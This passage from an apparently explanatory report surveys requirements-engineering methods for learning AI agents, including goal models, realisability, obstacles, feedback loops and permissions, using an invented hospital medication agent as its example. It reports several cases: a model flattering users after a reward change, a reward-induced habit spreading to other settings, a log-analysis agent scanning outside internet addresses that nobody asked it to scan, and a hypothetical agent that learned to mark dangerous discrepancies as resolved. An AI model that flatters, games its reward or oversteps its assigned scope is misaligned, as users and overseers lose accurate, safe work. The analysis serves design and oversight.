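A learning actor can fail to achieve the goal in the model because its training measure was a poor proxy for that goal, because it learned the wrong thing from a good measure, or because conditions changed. The repair depends on the cause, and there is at least a partial example of each from 2025 or 2026.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training behind it. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can be a poor proxy for the quality of an answer because users sometimes prefer one that agrees with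 them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

In i* terms, "the user liked the answer" *helps* the quality "the answer is good for the user", so it is weak evidence. A training process that gives it too much weight treats it as a *make* link, or sufficient evidence. OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have stopped the release, and it went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. This is OpenAI's own early account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes.

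A model can learn the wrong lesson from a reward. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward designed to encourage that personality tended to score answers higher if they contained creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet as training went on, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions.

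So the training rewarded a style in one setting, and the model also adopted it in others. In i* terms, an Agent that plays many Roles carried a habit from one Role into the rest. The example combines two separate faults. The reward was faulty, since nobody at OpenAI had meant to favor mentions of goblins, and the style spread to other settings. A style learned from a better reward for playfulness might have spread in the same way.

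A purer version could occur on the ward. Suppose an expert scores every training case correctly for patient safety, but all the small discrepancies in those cases happen to be harmless. The medication agent could learn to treat every small discrepancy as harmless and still get a perfect score. To notice the mistake, the supplier would have to test the agent on small discrepancies that are dangerous.

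**Changed conditions.** OpenAI's account of the flattery also mentions that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattering someone's plan to stop taking medication could do far more damage than flattering their holiday plan. The domain assumptions had changed, so the same behaviour mattered more. Something similar would happen on the ward if it began to admit patients with kidney failure, for whom a small difference in dose can be serious.

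An actor can also change its own conditions. OpenAI found many creature words in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and explains that its models' answers can end up in such data, so a model that writes about goblins can help teach its successor to do the same. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, so removing the original cause was by then not enough to remove the habit.

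### Feedback loops

The goblin loop ran through OpenAI's training data. In *Requirements Engineering for Feedback Loops in Software-Intensive Systems*, Kang and Meira-Góes are more concerned with loops that run through the outside world. They give the example of software that assigns police patrols according to past arrests. More patrols in a neighbourhood lead to more arrests there, and the software then learns from those arrests. Developers can easily miss such a loop because most testing tools work from a snapshot of the environment, and the effect may take years to show.

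To find loops in advance, Kang and Meira-Góes suggest *causal loop diagrams*. The analyst draws an arrow from one variable to another and labels it + if they rise and fall together, or - if one falls when the other rises. A closed circle of arrows is a feedback loop. If it contains an even number of minus signs, including none, it reinforces itself; if the number is odd, it dampens itself. The policing example has two loops:

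- Patrols raise arrests (+), and arrests raise patrols (+). With no minus signs, the loop reinforces itself.
- Arrests reduce the number of businesses (-), businesses raise economic activity (+), and economic activity reduces crime and so arrests (-). With two minus signs, this loop reinforces itself too.

The signs don't show how strong a loop is. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but old records put 60% of arrests in one of them, and arrests are proportional to patrols. If the software also assigns patrols in proportion to arrests, the biased 60 to 40 split never changes. If it instead assigns patrols in proportion to the *square* of arrests, the diagram is the same, but the district with more arrests gets 69% of patrols after one round and 84% after two.

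Kang and Meira-Góes propose adding such arrows to i* and other goal models. On the ward, one arrow would run from quick closures to their share of the next training data (+), and another from that share back to quick closures (+). A pharmacist who rechecks a sample of resolved cases adds a second loop. Quick closures raise the number of errors found (+), and if the supplier uses those errors in training, they reduce quick closures (-). This loop has one minus sign, so it counteracts the first. If the pharmacist rechecked only the escalated cases, the second loop would not exist.

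No diagram will include every loop, so Kang and Meira-Góes also recommend monitoring a running system for unexplained shifts in its inputs and outputs. If a harmful loop is the cause, the operator can bring people back into the decision, retrain the system on better data or shut it down. Monitoring would catch a medication agent that resolved 60% of discrepancies in March and 85% in June, but not one that had resolved 85% since its first day, because its rate would not have changed. Like Yu's links, the proposal is a research agenda, and the policing diagram is hypothetical.

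### How teams find out what they want

Teams that build AI agents already have to cope with behaviour they could not specify in advance. Cannavale and colleagues interviewed 36 practitioners about how they do it, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers label passages in interviews, compare them, and choose further interviewees to fill the gaps in the theory that emerges. They call the result Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery, or BARD. It describes a loop of four steps, with a tension that pushes the team from each step to the next:

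| Step | What the team does | Tension that leads to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decides what needs an AI agent and what ordinary software can do | Requirement against implementation |
| Build | Writes the prompt and chooses the model and tools | Control against unpredictability |
| Observe | Judges behaviour with test sets, edge cases and repeated runs | Client against technical team |
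| Revise | Turns failures into new requirements | Fixed specification against requirements learned from failure |

The first tension concerns the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives. Developers write it like code, but it also sets out what the AI agent must do, and in some projects it replaces a separate specification. One participant called defining it a requirements decision, while another called it a technical tweak. The second tension is that a team that constrains the agent too tightly loses the flexibility it chose an AI agent for.

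The study's most useful finding for requirements is in the last step, where teams learn from their AI agents. One participant's team had built an agent to analyse logs and given it the persona of an analyst. The agent took the persona too literally and began to write scripts to scan outside internet addresses. No requirement prohibited this because nobody had thought of it. Another team reviewed its failures and added a requirement against unfounded confidence, and its product manager delayed the release. In Yu's notation, the team LEARNS-THRU the AI agent, as well as the other way round.

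The client or management, rather than the builders, usually has the final say, and the client decides whether the behaviour is good enough. When Cannavale and colleagues showed them the theory, some of their interviewees added that compliance rules, such as the EU's AI Act, can block or change a requirement before anyone tests the behaviour. The decision-makers in this account do not include people like the ward's patients, who neither order the system nor approve it.

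Teams could ask such people directly. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a study of a human resources chatbot. The researchers interviewed six employees about trust, held a workshop with five AI experts, and turned the concerns into explicit requirements. The survey also finds that more research is still needed on how to identify stakeholders, learn their needs and reach agreement.

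The BARD sample limits what we can conclude. Of the 36 participants, 26 were software developers or engineers, so the study's findings about clients' authority come mostly from people who build software. Twenty-two participants worked in Europe and 14 in Canada or the United States. Cannavale and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts, referrals and a public LinkedIn post. They relied on interviews alone and did not examine prompts or test suites. Six participants reviewed the finished theory and confirmed it, but their own interviews had contributed to it.

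The loop doesn't apply to every project either. One participant on a small, well-defined project wrote a simple specification at the start, and it held. Cannavale and colleagues expect their theory to fit less well in heavily regulated or safety-critical fields, which would include a hospital ward.

### Do goal models still apply?

Cannavale and colleagues keep the word "agent" from the older research but treat the engineering problem as new. Bo Yu and Lei Zhao (2026), in *4D-ARE*, go further and argue that goal models do not carry over to AI agents built on language models. (Bo Yu is a third researcher of that name.) They had built an AI agent for a bank, and the agent could retrieve all the relevant data. When a manager asked why a region had reached only 80% of its target, the agent replied with more figures and no explanation. Yu and Zhao blame themselves because they had never specified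 what the agent should reason about.

They give three reasons why KAOS, i* and Tropos would not have helped. First, the methods assume that agents behave consistently, but language models are probabilistic. Second, the methods treat obstacles as exceptions, but a language model needs prohibitions among its main instructions. Third, the methods lead to specifications for code, but developers configure a language model with a prompt.

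The first reason is wrong, at least about i*. Eric Yu asked analysts not to rule out any behaviour by an actor, and expects Agents to fall short of their Roles. The second is a good warning about emphasis. In the bank pilot, the AI agent suggested reassigning underperforming staff until Yu and Zhao explicitly forbade it. But a goal model can include a prohibition, since it is a goal that something should never happen. The third reason concerns the form of the output. Yu and Zhao themselves generate a prompt of about 200 lines from the structured files their method produces, and a developer could generate one from a goal model in the same way.

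Yijun Yu's i* model of an AI agent system is a counterexample. It breaks the goal "execute tool" into four ordinary parts: read the request, check its parameters, carry out the action and return the result. The language model may be unpredictable, but the rest of the system still has to do these things.

4D-ARE's replacement for goal models organises an explanation into results, the activities behind them, the resources available, and the wider environment. In a comparison on 20 questions, the average number of causes per answer rose from 1.5 to 4.2, and breaches of the agent's limits fell from 2.1 to 0.1. Yu and Zhao call these results preliminary. They wrote the questions themselves, one person did the counting, and the pilot involved one bank and three experts. The other agent had only general instructions, so the result supports writing a specification but does not show that a goal model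 would have done worse. The number of causes is also a poor measure of how good an explanation is, because it includes every cause in an answer, whether or not it is correct.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering*, agree that a goal model completed before the software runs is no longer enough. They draw the opposite conclusion from it, and have the AI agent refine its goals while it works, using the AND- and OR-refinements of KAOS. They call this Runtime Goal Refinement. The AI agent sorts each sub-goal into one of two classes:

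- A *runtime requirement* is clear enough to carry out or to break down further.
- A *runtime expectation* needs the user, because information is missing or because several options would satisfy the instruction.

Van Lamsweerde used "expectation" for an assumption about the world that the machine cannot enforce, so the word has a different meaning here. When the AI agent meets a runtime expectation, it must stop and ask. For example, if it is told to buy a hamburger and the screen shows six, it must ask which one to buy instead of choosing one itself.

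Sun and colleagues built Fairy, an AI agent that operates phone apps in this way, and compared it with four others on deliberately vague instructions. One instruction was to find "some good hotels" in London and send a few to a friend, when the user wanted the top two with a rating of at least 8.5. On the complex tasks, Fairy met 70.8% of the users' requirements. The best of the other agents, Mobile-Agent-E, completed 62.3% of the key steps but met only 25.0% of the requirements, because it often did much of a task that differed from the one the user had in mind.

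The comparison favours Fairy because it was the only agent that could ask questions. It shows that asking helps, but not that KAOS is the reason. When Sun and colleagues also ran the other agents with complete instructions, Mobile-Agent-E met 38.2% of requirements on complex tasks, while Fairy, still starting from vague instructions, met 67.9%. So asking was not Fairy's only advantage. It also plans in more layers and reads the screen more accurately. The benchmark has only 30 tasks, six of them complex, all designed by Sun and colleagues. A language model played the user, and the main tests ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken.

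Fairy also learns, in a way that suits requirements work. After each task it writes down what went well or badly and maps the app's screens. It cannot alter these notes during a task. Sun and colleagues tested it on ten tasks chosen because memory matters for them. After practising the tasks three times, Fairy met 95.2% of requirements with its notes and 71.4% without. The lessons are in plain language, so an analyst can read them. If the medication agent had kept such notes, somebody might have found one saying that small discrepancies close faster when marked as resolved.

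On the ward, choosing between "escalate" and "mark as resolved" is an OR-refinement, so under Sun and colleagues' rule the medication agent would have to ask a person every time. That would be safe, but it would take away most of the freedom that made the agent useful. Whoever delegates the work should decide how much freedom to leave. The rule has another weakness when the actor learns. Fairy's planner, itself a language model, decides whether a sub-goal is clear or needs the user's input. A medication agent that had learned to regard small discrepancies as harmless would see only one option, so it would not ask.

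## When can a goal be assigned to an actor?

Before assigning the medication agent a goal, the hospital needs to know whether the agent can achieve it. KAOS (Knowledge Acquisition in autOmated Specification) includes a test for this.

In KAOS, an *agent* is any active part of a system, such as a person, a sensor or a program. An analyst starts with a broad goal that several agents must achieve together, and breaks it into smaller goals until each needs only one agent. *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) applies the method to London's ambulance service. The goal there is that within three minutes of an urgent call, a free ambulance no more than 11 minutes away should receive its orders and set off. A control assistant records the call, the dispatching software picks an ambulance, and the crew drives.

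A bottom-level goal is a *requirement* if the analyst assigns it to the software under development, and an *expectation*, which the software cannot enforce, if it goes to a person or an outside device. For example, "Pick the most suitable ambulance" is an expectation if a human dispatcher does it and a requirement if the software does. The analyst therefore also decides how much to automate when assigning goals.

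### What an agent must observe and control

A goal is *realisable* by an agent if the agent can observe and control what it needs in order to guarantee it. Letier and van Lamsweerde define this formally. Each agent has some variables that it monitors and others that it controls, and a rule that sets the controlled variables on the basis of what has happened so far. RUN(*ag*) is the set of all the ways events can unfold when agent *ag* follows its rule. HIST(*G*) is the set of all the ways events can unfold that satisfy the goal *G*. The goal is realisable by the agent if there is some rule for which

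RUN(*ag*) = HIST(*G*)

The equals sign means that an agent cannot realise a goal by behaving more restrictively than the goal requires. Suppose a controller has to switch on a mine's pump whenever the water is high, but cannot observe the water level. It could satisfy the goal by always leaving the pump on. But the goal also allows the pump to be off when the water is low, so the two sets differ and the goal is not realisable. Similarly, a medication agent that cannot tell which discrepancies are dangerous could satisfy "escalate every dangerous discrepancy" by escalating everything.

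In practice nobody compares sets of possible histories. Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a goal is unrealisable by an agent if, and only if, at least one of five conditions holds. They also provide a catalogue of repairs for each condition:

| Condition | Example | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't monitor something the goal mentions | Dispatching software can't see where the incident is | Add an incident form, and make someone responsible for its accuracy |
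| The agent can't control something the goal constrains | The software can't drive the ambulance | Add a milestone: the software issues an order, then the crew sets off |
| The goal depends on the future | A crossing gate must be open if no train will come in the next few minutes | Weaken the timing |
| Outside events can make the goal impossible | No ambulance nearby is free | Always keep one free nearby, or exempt such cases |
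| The goal has no deadline | A monitor must "eventually" sound an alarm when a patient's pulse is critical | Add a time limit |

An analyst who has ruled out all five conditions can assign the goal, because the list of conditions is complete. The catalogue of repairs doesn't include every possible repair, and a repair can introduce a new assumption. The aircraft's wheel sensor, a repair of the first kind in the table, introduced the assumption that failed on a wet runway.

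### A repair on the ward

Suppose the hospital wants a pharmacist to review every dangerous discrepancy within two hours. In the notation of KAOS, where ◇ with a time limit means "at some point within that time", the goal is

dangerous ⇒ ◇≤2h reviewed

The medication agent cannot be assigned this goal. It can compare two records, but it may not have the facts about the patient needed to judge whether a difference is dangerous. It also controls only the status field, not what the pharmacist does.

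The first repair in the table replaces "dangerous" with something the agent can observe. A senior pharmacist keeps a list of the differences that are dangerous, and a discrepancy counts as flagged if it is on the list. The milestone repair then divides the two hours between the medication agent and the pharmacist on duty. That leaves the case in which no pharmacist is on duty, so the hospital also has to arrange the rota:

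| Goal | Who achieves it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| flagged ⇔ dangerous | Senior pharmacist | Expectation |
| flagged ⇒ ◇≤5min escalated | Medication agent | Requirement |
| escalated ⇒ ◇≤115min reviewed | Pharmacist on duty | Expectation |
| A pharmacist is always on duty | Hospital managers | Expectation |

Together the four goals imply the original one. Only one of them is a requirement, so most of the patient's safety now depends on people, whom developers can't program. The medication agent also no longer judges danger, which may be what the hospital bought it to do. Because no list can cover every combination of medicines and illnesses, the hospital could instead assign the goal in the first row to the agent's learned model, but the method then runs into difficulties.

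### Obstacles and partial success

Even without learning, a realisable goal can fail. First drafts of goals tend to be too ideal, as van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, observe, because they take it for granted that people and devices behave as expected. An obstacle is a condition under which the goal fails even though the software follows its specification. Formally, *O* is an obstacle to the goal *G*, given what the analyst knows about the domain (*Dom*), if two things hold:

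- *O* and *Dom* together imply that *G* is false.
- *O* does not contradict *Dom*, so it could really happen.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier identify three obstacles to the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it moves on the runway: the wheels may not be out, they may be blocked, or the aircraft may be aquaplaning. The list is complete only if the wheels always turn when none of these occurs. The analyst has to know whether that is true of aircraft, because it can't be derived by logic alone. So an analysis can be complete relative to what its author knew and still miss the obstacle that causes an accident.

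On the ward, a new medicine missing from the list is an obstacle to the first goal in the table. A pharmacist who gets so many escalations that they click through them unread is an obstacle to the third. The hospital can eliminate an obstacle, make it less likely, or tolerate it and limit the damage. It could, for example, treat every medicine missing from the list as dangerous, but this would make the second obstacle worse. How much the hospital should do depends on how likely and how severe each failure is.

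Some obstacles will remain, so the hospital has to decide how often the goal may fail. Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, handle this by attaching a measurable quantity to the goal, which for the ambulances is the response time over all reported incidents. Government standards required a response within 14 minutes in 95% of cases and within eight minutes in 50%. In their example specification, the service meets these time limits in only 80% and 35% of cases.

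They prefer such targets to the numerical weights common in goal models, because nobody can say what it means for "fast intervention" to be satisfied to a degree of 0.7, or check it once the system is running. The same criticism applies to the +75 for safety in the earlier GRL model of the ward. Such a figure can help compare two alternatives. But while a hospital can measure the percentage of dangerous discrepancies caught, no later count of patients could show that the +75 should have been +60.

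### What learning breaks

Suppose the hospital does let the medication agent judge which discrepancies are dangerous, and sets a target of catching 95% of them. The following figures are invented. On wards whose old cases were in the training data, the agent catches 96%. On new wards it catches 80%. New wards supply 30% of the dangerous discrepancies, so overall the agent catches

0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 80% = 67.2% + 24% = 91.2%

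A supplier who tested the agent only on familiar wards would truthfully report that it meets the target, but in this hospital it doesn't. If a share *n* of the cases comes from new wards, the agent catches 96 - 16*n* per cent, which is at least 95 only if *n* is at most 1/16, or 6.25%. So the hospital can assign the goal to this agent only if *n* stays within that limit, and the specification should state the limit next to the 95% target.

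The hospital could retrain the agent, which would have to catch about 92.7% of discrepancies on new wards to reach the overall target. It could also split the goal by cases, another tactic in Letier and van Lamsweerde's catalogue, and send the new wards' discrepancies to a pharmacist. If the pharmacist catches 97% of them, the overall rate rises to 96.3%. The worst solution would be to keep the share of new wards below 6.25%. The hospital would meet its target, but the agent would still miss one in five dangerous discrepancies on those wards. A separate target for each ward would prevent that.

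A deeper problem is that realisability, by definition, requires only that a suitable rule *exists*. This is enough for conventional software, because a programmer can then write the rule. For a learning actor, training may produce a different rule even when a suitable one exists and the data contain all the necessary clues. Nobody can tell by inspecting the agent's inputs and outputs whether it has learned the right rule, so the hospital has to test it, and test results are uncertain. If the supplier measured the 96% on only 100 dangerous discrepancies, the true rate could easily be as low as 90%.

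A good result can also become outdated. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) warns that as models, data and policies change, old thresholds and alert rules may no longer represent acceptable behaviour. Somebody at the hospital therefore has to keep counting how many cases come from new wards, and this expectation must be assigned too. Tests of a learned component can also show that the target set for it by the wider system was unrealistic, as *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) points out, in which case the design of the system has to change.

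### Goals that depend on data: a police case

Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026) ran into these problems on a real project, which they describe in *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*. They used KAOS to design a system that helps a British law enforcement agency identify suspects in online child sexual abuse. The agency's investigators have far more material than they can read, so the system searches chat logs and forum posts for signs that a case deserves priority.

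The team interviewed 11 investigators and drew up 557 distinct goals, of which 499 concerned what the system should do. It classed 203 of these as assumptions about the environment, which this report calls expectations, and selected 30 of the rest for the prototype.

Ordinary KAOS soon proved insufficient. Investigators meant different things by "high harm", and no model could learn to detect it until someone had described how it appears in a text. The team therefore added a step called *data elicitation*, in which psychologists and linguists labelled passages in 339 cases. This produced 636 behavioural labels and nearly 89,000 labelled passages, plus a separate set of linguistic labels. The team then matched the labels to the concepts in the goals. When a concept had no label, the team extended the labels, asked for more data, or changed the goal.

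Only 17% of the behavioural labels corresponded to anything in the goal model. The team had labelled broadly at first because it didn't yet know which goals the data could support, and it could label more selectively once it did. This is an argument for working on goals and data together from the start. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) finds a lack of studies that focus on data requirements in this way.

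The team gave a goal to a learned model only if signs of it appeared in the text and labelled examples existed. Goals that depended on legal thresholds, for example, did not go to models. Of the 30 goals, 15 went to learned models, 13 to ordinary software and two to investigators. Each learned model's specification gave the form of the input, the probability the model should output, and minimum test scores for *recall* and *precision*. Recall is the share of real instances that the model finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are correct. Alrajeh and colleagues give a recall of at least 0.85 and a precision of at least 0.75 as an example.

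They report results for two types of model, BERT, a language model that they trained further on the labelled passages, and a system that learns logical rules:

| Labelled examples | BERT: precision | BERT: recall | Rule learner: precision | Rule learner: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 957 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 664 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 72 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Under the example minimums, the team would assign the first job to BERT, the third to the rule learner, and the second to neither. The team couldn't have known this before training and testing both models, so every assignment was provisional. Perfect recall on so few labelled examples is also weak evidence of performance on future cases.

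Alrajeh and colleagues conclude that three assumptions of KAOS fail for learned models:

- Monitorability becomes *conditional*. The model doesn't observe the offence, only a text that may or may not contain recognisable signs of it.
- Realisability becomes *probabilistic*. It depends on whether the data are adequate and whether the model can learn the distinction.
- Assignment becomes *iterative*. Poor test results send the team back to the data, the goals or a different choice of agent.

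One proposal is to add a notion of "data realisability" to KAOS, along with partial satisfaction for learned operations. Partial satisfaction has a precedent in Letier and van Lamsweerde's 2004 work, which put probabilities on goals. But the probability that an ambulance arrives in time, for example, depends on traffic and staffing, whereas a model's recall depends partly on who labelled which passages, and classical KAOS has no place to record that.

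The evidence comes from one agency and one type of crime. It shows how well models classified text, not whether investigators found suspects sooner. The team prioritized recall over precision because missing a suspect seemed worse than a false alarm. But a false alarm can put an innocent person under suspicion. To prevent harm from false alarms, the design relies on the expectation that investigators will treat each prediction as advice and check it before they act.

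### Working back from failures

Alrajeh and colleagues started with goals and found out what the data could support. REAL, the framework of Bennaceur and colleagues, starts with failures instead. A team searches systematically for situations in which the system violates a requirement, discards those outside the system's intended operating conditions, and groups the remaining failures into obstacles. The team then changes the specification *S* (including the training data and the learned model), the requirement *R* or the domain assumptions *D*, and tests again.

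In the braking simulator, the obstacle behind many failures was that children look small to the camera. Bennaceur and colleagues tried several repairs:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detection model | 17% more accurate but 28% slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Training on 1,000 more examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
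| Retraining on 50 labelled failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking at 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

The last repair is the most interesting for assignment because it doesn't change the learned model. The model still detects the child with low confidence, but the rest of the system no longer requires a confident detection. On the ward, the equivalent would be a rule that the medication agent escalates whenever its confidence is low.

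Bennaceur and colleagues conclude that repair takes coordinated changes at several levels. Their results support this only in part. Extra training alone ended the collisions with children in normal weather and raised successful braking in moderate fog from 0% to 100%. The extra examples came from a dataset of simulated pedestrians, so the model may have learned what children look like in a simulator. The evaluation also did not compare REAL with another process.

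It involved no real stakeholders either, which matters because the framework allows a team to change *R* and *D*. When a car fails in fog, the team can improve the car or declare fog outside its operating conditions. Either change removes the failure from the tests. Bennaceur and colleagues required the car to handle 50% fog but excluded extreme fog. A manufacturer under pressure might set a different limit. Likewise, the hospital could "repair" its 91.2% by lowering the target to 90%, and the patients on new wards would have no say unless someone asked them.

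### What to write in the specification

In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry proposes that when nobody can state the rule a learned component should follow, its specification should instead contain the measures used to evaluate the component, the acceptable values of those measures, and the facts about the component's context that justify those values.

Berry's example is software that finds images with stop signs. Given 1,000 images, 200 of them with a stop sign, it returns 400, of which 190 are correct. Its recall is 190/200, or 95%, and its precision is 190/400, or 47.5%. This could be good enough for collecting training images, because people can remove the false alarms by checking 400 images instead of 1,000. In a self-driving car the same software would be dangerous, because more than half of its detections would be false and the car would keep stopping for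 no reason in front of other drivers. Whether given values of recall and precision are acceptable therefore depends on the context.

Checking by people has a limit that the example also brings out. Whoever looks through the 400 returned images can remove false alarms, but the ten missed stop signs are among the 600 images that nobody looks at. The medication agent's specification needs to allow for the same asymmetry:

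- *Measures:* the share of dangerous discrepancies that it escalates (recall), and the share of its escalations that are dangerous (precision).
- *Acceptable values:* recall of at least 95% on every ward, and precision of at least 40%.
- *Context:* a pharmacist reviews every escalation, but nobody reviews the discrepancies that the agent marks as resolved.

The 40% is invented, like the other figures for the ward. It is meant to rule out an agent that achieves perfect recall by escalating everything. The equals sign in the definition of realisability served the same purpose in the mine pump example. If pharmacists start to click through escalations without reading them, the context has changed and 40% is too low.

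Berry suggests basing the acceptable values on how well people do the same task. That works for stop signs, where Berry guesses that people reach about 99%. It works less well where people disagree about the right answer, as the investigators did over "high harm", or where stakeholders want the machine because people do the task badly. Berry also accepts that the final decision requires judgment, since a component may narrowly miss one threshold and pass all the others.

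### Goals that nobody assigned

All these methods deal with goals that people assign. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) object in *Superintelligence Safety* that this leaves out the goals a machine forms itself. In methods such as Tropos, designers derive each program's goals from the stakeholders' goals before the system runs, so the two agree if the designers do this correctly. But an AI system may also create goals while it is running, and nobody has checked those against what the stakeholders want. Kaindl and Ferdigg had in mind a hypothetical machine far more capable than people, and they called for a new theory that includes both the stakeholders' goals and the machine's, and allows the machine's goals to change.

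Systems in 2026 do form goals as they run, or at least subgoals. Fairy, the AI agent that operates phone apps, does this by breaking down its user's instruction. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) tested an AI agent system on seven questions about investments, running each three times. The system's parts interacted between 5 and 41 times, depending on the question. A trade within the agreed limits passed an automatic check, and one that broke two limits also had to go through an approval step. Throughout, each part kept the responsibilities its designers had given it. So designers can assign goals to the parts of a system without foreseeing its steps, and the objection is too strong for subgoals of this kind. However, the test covered only one deployment, and the designers had placed the controls where they expected trouble.

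A harder case is the log-analysis agent that Cannavale and colleagues heard about in an interview. It began writing scripts to scan outside internet addresses, a goal nobody had assigned. KAOS accepts a set of subgoals if, together with the facts of the domain, they imply the goal above them. Scanning addresses may well have helped to analyse the logs, so KAOS could accept it as a subgoal. The realisability test would not have excluded it either, because the agent evidently could do it. An explicit prohibition would have ruled it out, but nobody had thought of one. Kaindl and Ferdigg's objection still holds in this case.

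The medication agent's preference for speed came from training, so it fits neither of their categories. The hospital did not assign it, and the agent did not form it on the job. No step in KAOS would have derived it from the hospital's own goals.

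## How much freedom should a machine be given, and how is that specified?

Whoever assigns the medication agent a goal also has to decide what the agent may do to reach it. KAOS tests whether an actor *can* achieve a goal, but not whether anyone has permitted the actor to act or whether the people who rely on it have reason to trust it. Secure Tropos, an extension of Tropos, records ability, permission and trust separately.

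### Charged with acting, but not allowed to

Giorgini, Massacci and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling Security Requirements Through Ownership, Permission and Delegation*, refined Secure Tropos after studying how an Italian university complied with privacy law. Their models contain these relations:

- *Ownership.* The owner of a goal, task or resource has full authority over who may use it. Students own their personal data, even though the data sit on the university's servers.
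- *Delegation of permission.* The recipient may do this *at most*, and need not do it at all.
- *Delegation of execution.* The recipient must do *at least* this.
- *Trust.* One actor can trust another not to overstep a permission, or trust it to deliver what it has to do. Either kind of trust can exist without the other.

An ordinary dependency in i* or Tropos combines delegation of execution with trust that the dependee will deliver, and leaves permission out. That can hide a mistake. In one of their examples, the professors Peter and Paul both need information about their students in order to counsel them. Peter charges Carol with providing it, and Paul charges Sam, who manages the student IT system. The students have given Sam permission to use their data, but nobody has given it to Carol. The checking tool works with two rules, simplified here:

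- An actor *should do* a job if someone has charged it with the job and it has the capability.
- An actor *can execute* a job if it should do the job **and** has permission.

Both Carol and Sam should do the job, but only Sam can execute it. In plain i*, Peter's dependency on Carol would look as sound as Paul's on Sam. A conscientious employee in Carol's position might notice the problem and ask, but software that happened to hold a database password could fetch the data without asking.

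The opposite error is to give too much permission. *Requirements Engineering meets Trust Management* (Giorgini, Massacci and colleagues, 2004) tried an earlier version of the method on a health-care model in which only a patient's own clinicians were supposed to see the patient's data. Patients trusted the health authority with their records, the authority trusted the hospital, the hospital trusted its information system, and the information system trusted clinicians. Each link seems reasonable, but the automatic check found that together they authorised every clinician to see every patient's data. The paper fixed this by letting the information system trust only the patient's own clinician, who could not pass the permission on. A clinician who wants a colleague's opinion then needs the patient's consent. The test model had only two patients and three clinicians, and a real hospital would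 have too many such chains to trace by eye.

Organisations sometimes have to rely on actors they don't trust, such as a new outside supplier. Giorgini and colleagues suggest appointing a trusted monitor. If the actor hands the job to someone else, the monitoring has to follow the job. The monitor may need permission to see the data, so the analyst has to model that permission too.

The medication agent on the ward was rightly trusted to stay within its permissions, but it did less than the job it was trusted to do. Tighter access to patients' records would therefore not have helped. Monitoring its work might have, for example by having the pharmacist recheck a sample of resolved cases.

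### Does the job need an AI agent?

A hospital can also avoid the question of how much freedom to give by choosing software that has very little. Arora and colleagues want teams to consider this before they choose an architecture, and to write down the answer in an *Agency Justification Record*. It has six criteria, which they apply to the discharge system and to an AI agent that would review proposed changes to a company's code:

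| Criterion | Hospital discharge | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fix the steps or their order beforehand | Met: many exceptions across several systems | Not met: a team can list most of the checks |
| The context is unstructured | Met: clinical notes, insurers' letters | Not met: code changes and explicit style rules |
| The task requires actions in several systems | Met: health records, insurers' portals | Not met: read-only access to code changes |
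| Someone can evaluate progress | Met: status of discrepancies, clinician's signature | Met: accuracy of comments |
| The team can limit the harm | Met: a clinician approves the result | Met: a developer checks comments before they appear |
| The gain over a simpler approach is worth the complexity, by a measure set beforehand | Accepted: at least 20% fewer delays and errors over 90 patients | Not met: little gain expected |

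A good candidate meets most of the criteria. The code-review agent fails four, so Arora and colleagues reject it in favour of a fixed pipeline. The pipeline sends each code change to a language model with a prompt, but the model no longer decides what to do next.

Some conditions rule out an AI agent however many criteria it meets:

- A fixed workflow already does the job adequately.
- Nobody can verify the outcomes.
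- The actions are irreversible or high-stakes.
- The team wants several AI agents because the design looks neat, without evidence that they do better.

The third condition, read literally, would exclude the discharge system, since a mistake there can injure a patient. Arora and colleagues presumably accept the system because a clinician must approve the result. But approval limits the harm only if the clinician can see what the software decided, and in the invented failure the summary left out the discrepancy that mattered.

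The sixth criterion makes the decision falsifiable because the team commits to a number before building anything. The test in the example is rather weak, though. Suppose 30% of discharges now contain a reconciliation error, a figure invented for this calculation. Among 90 patients, that would be 27 errors on average, so a 20% reduction means 21 or fewer. A system that changed nothing would pass by luck about one time in ten, and a system that did cut errors by 20% would fail about half the time. A reliable answer would require many more patients.

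### Writing the limits down

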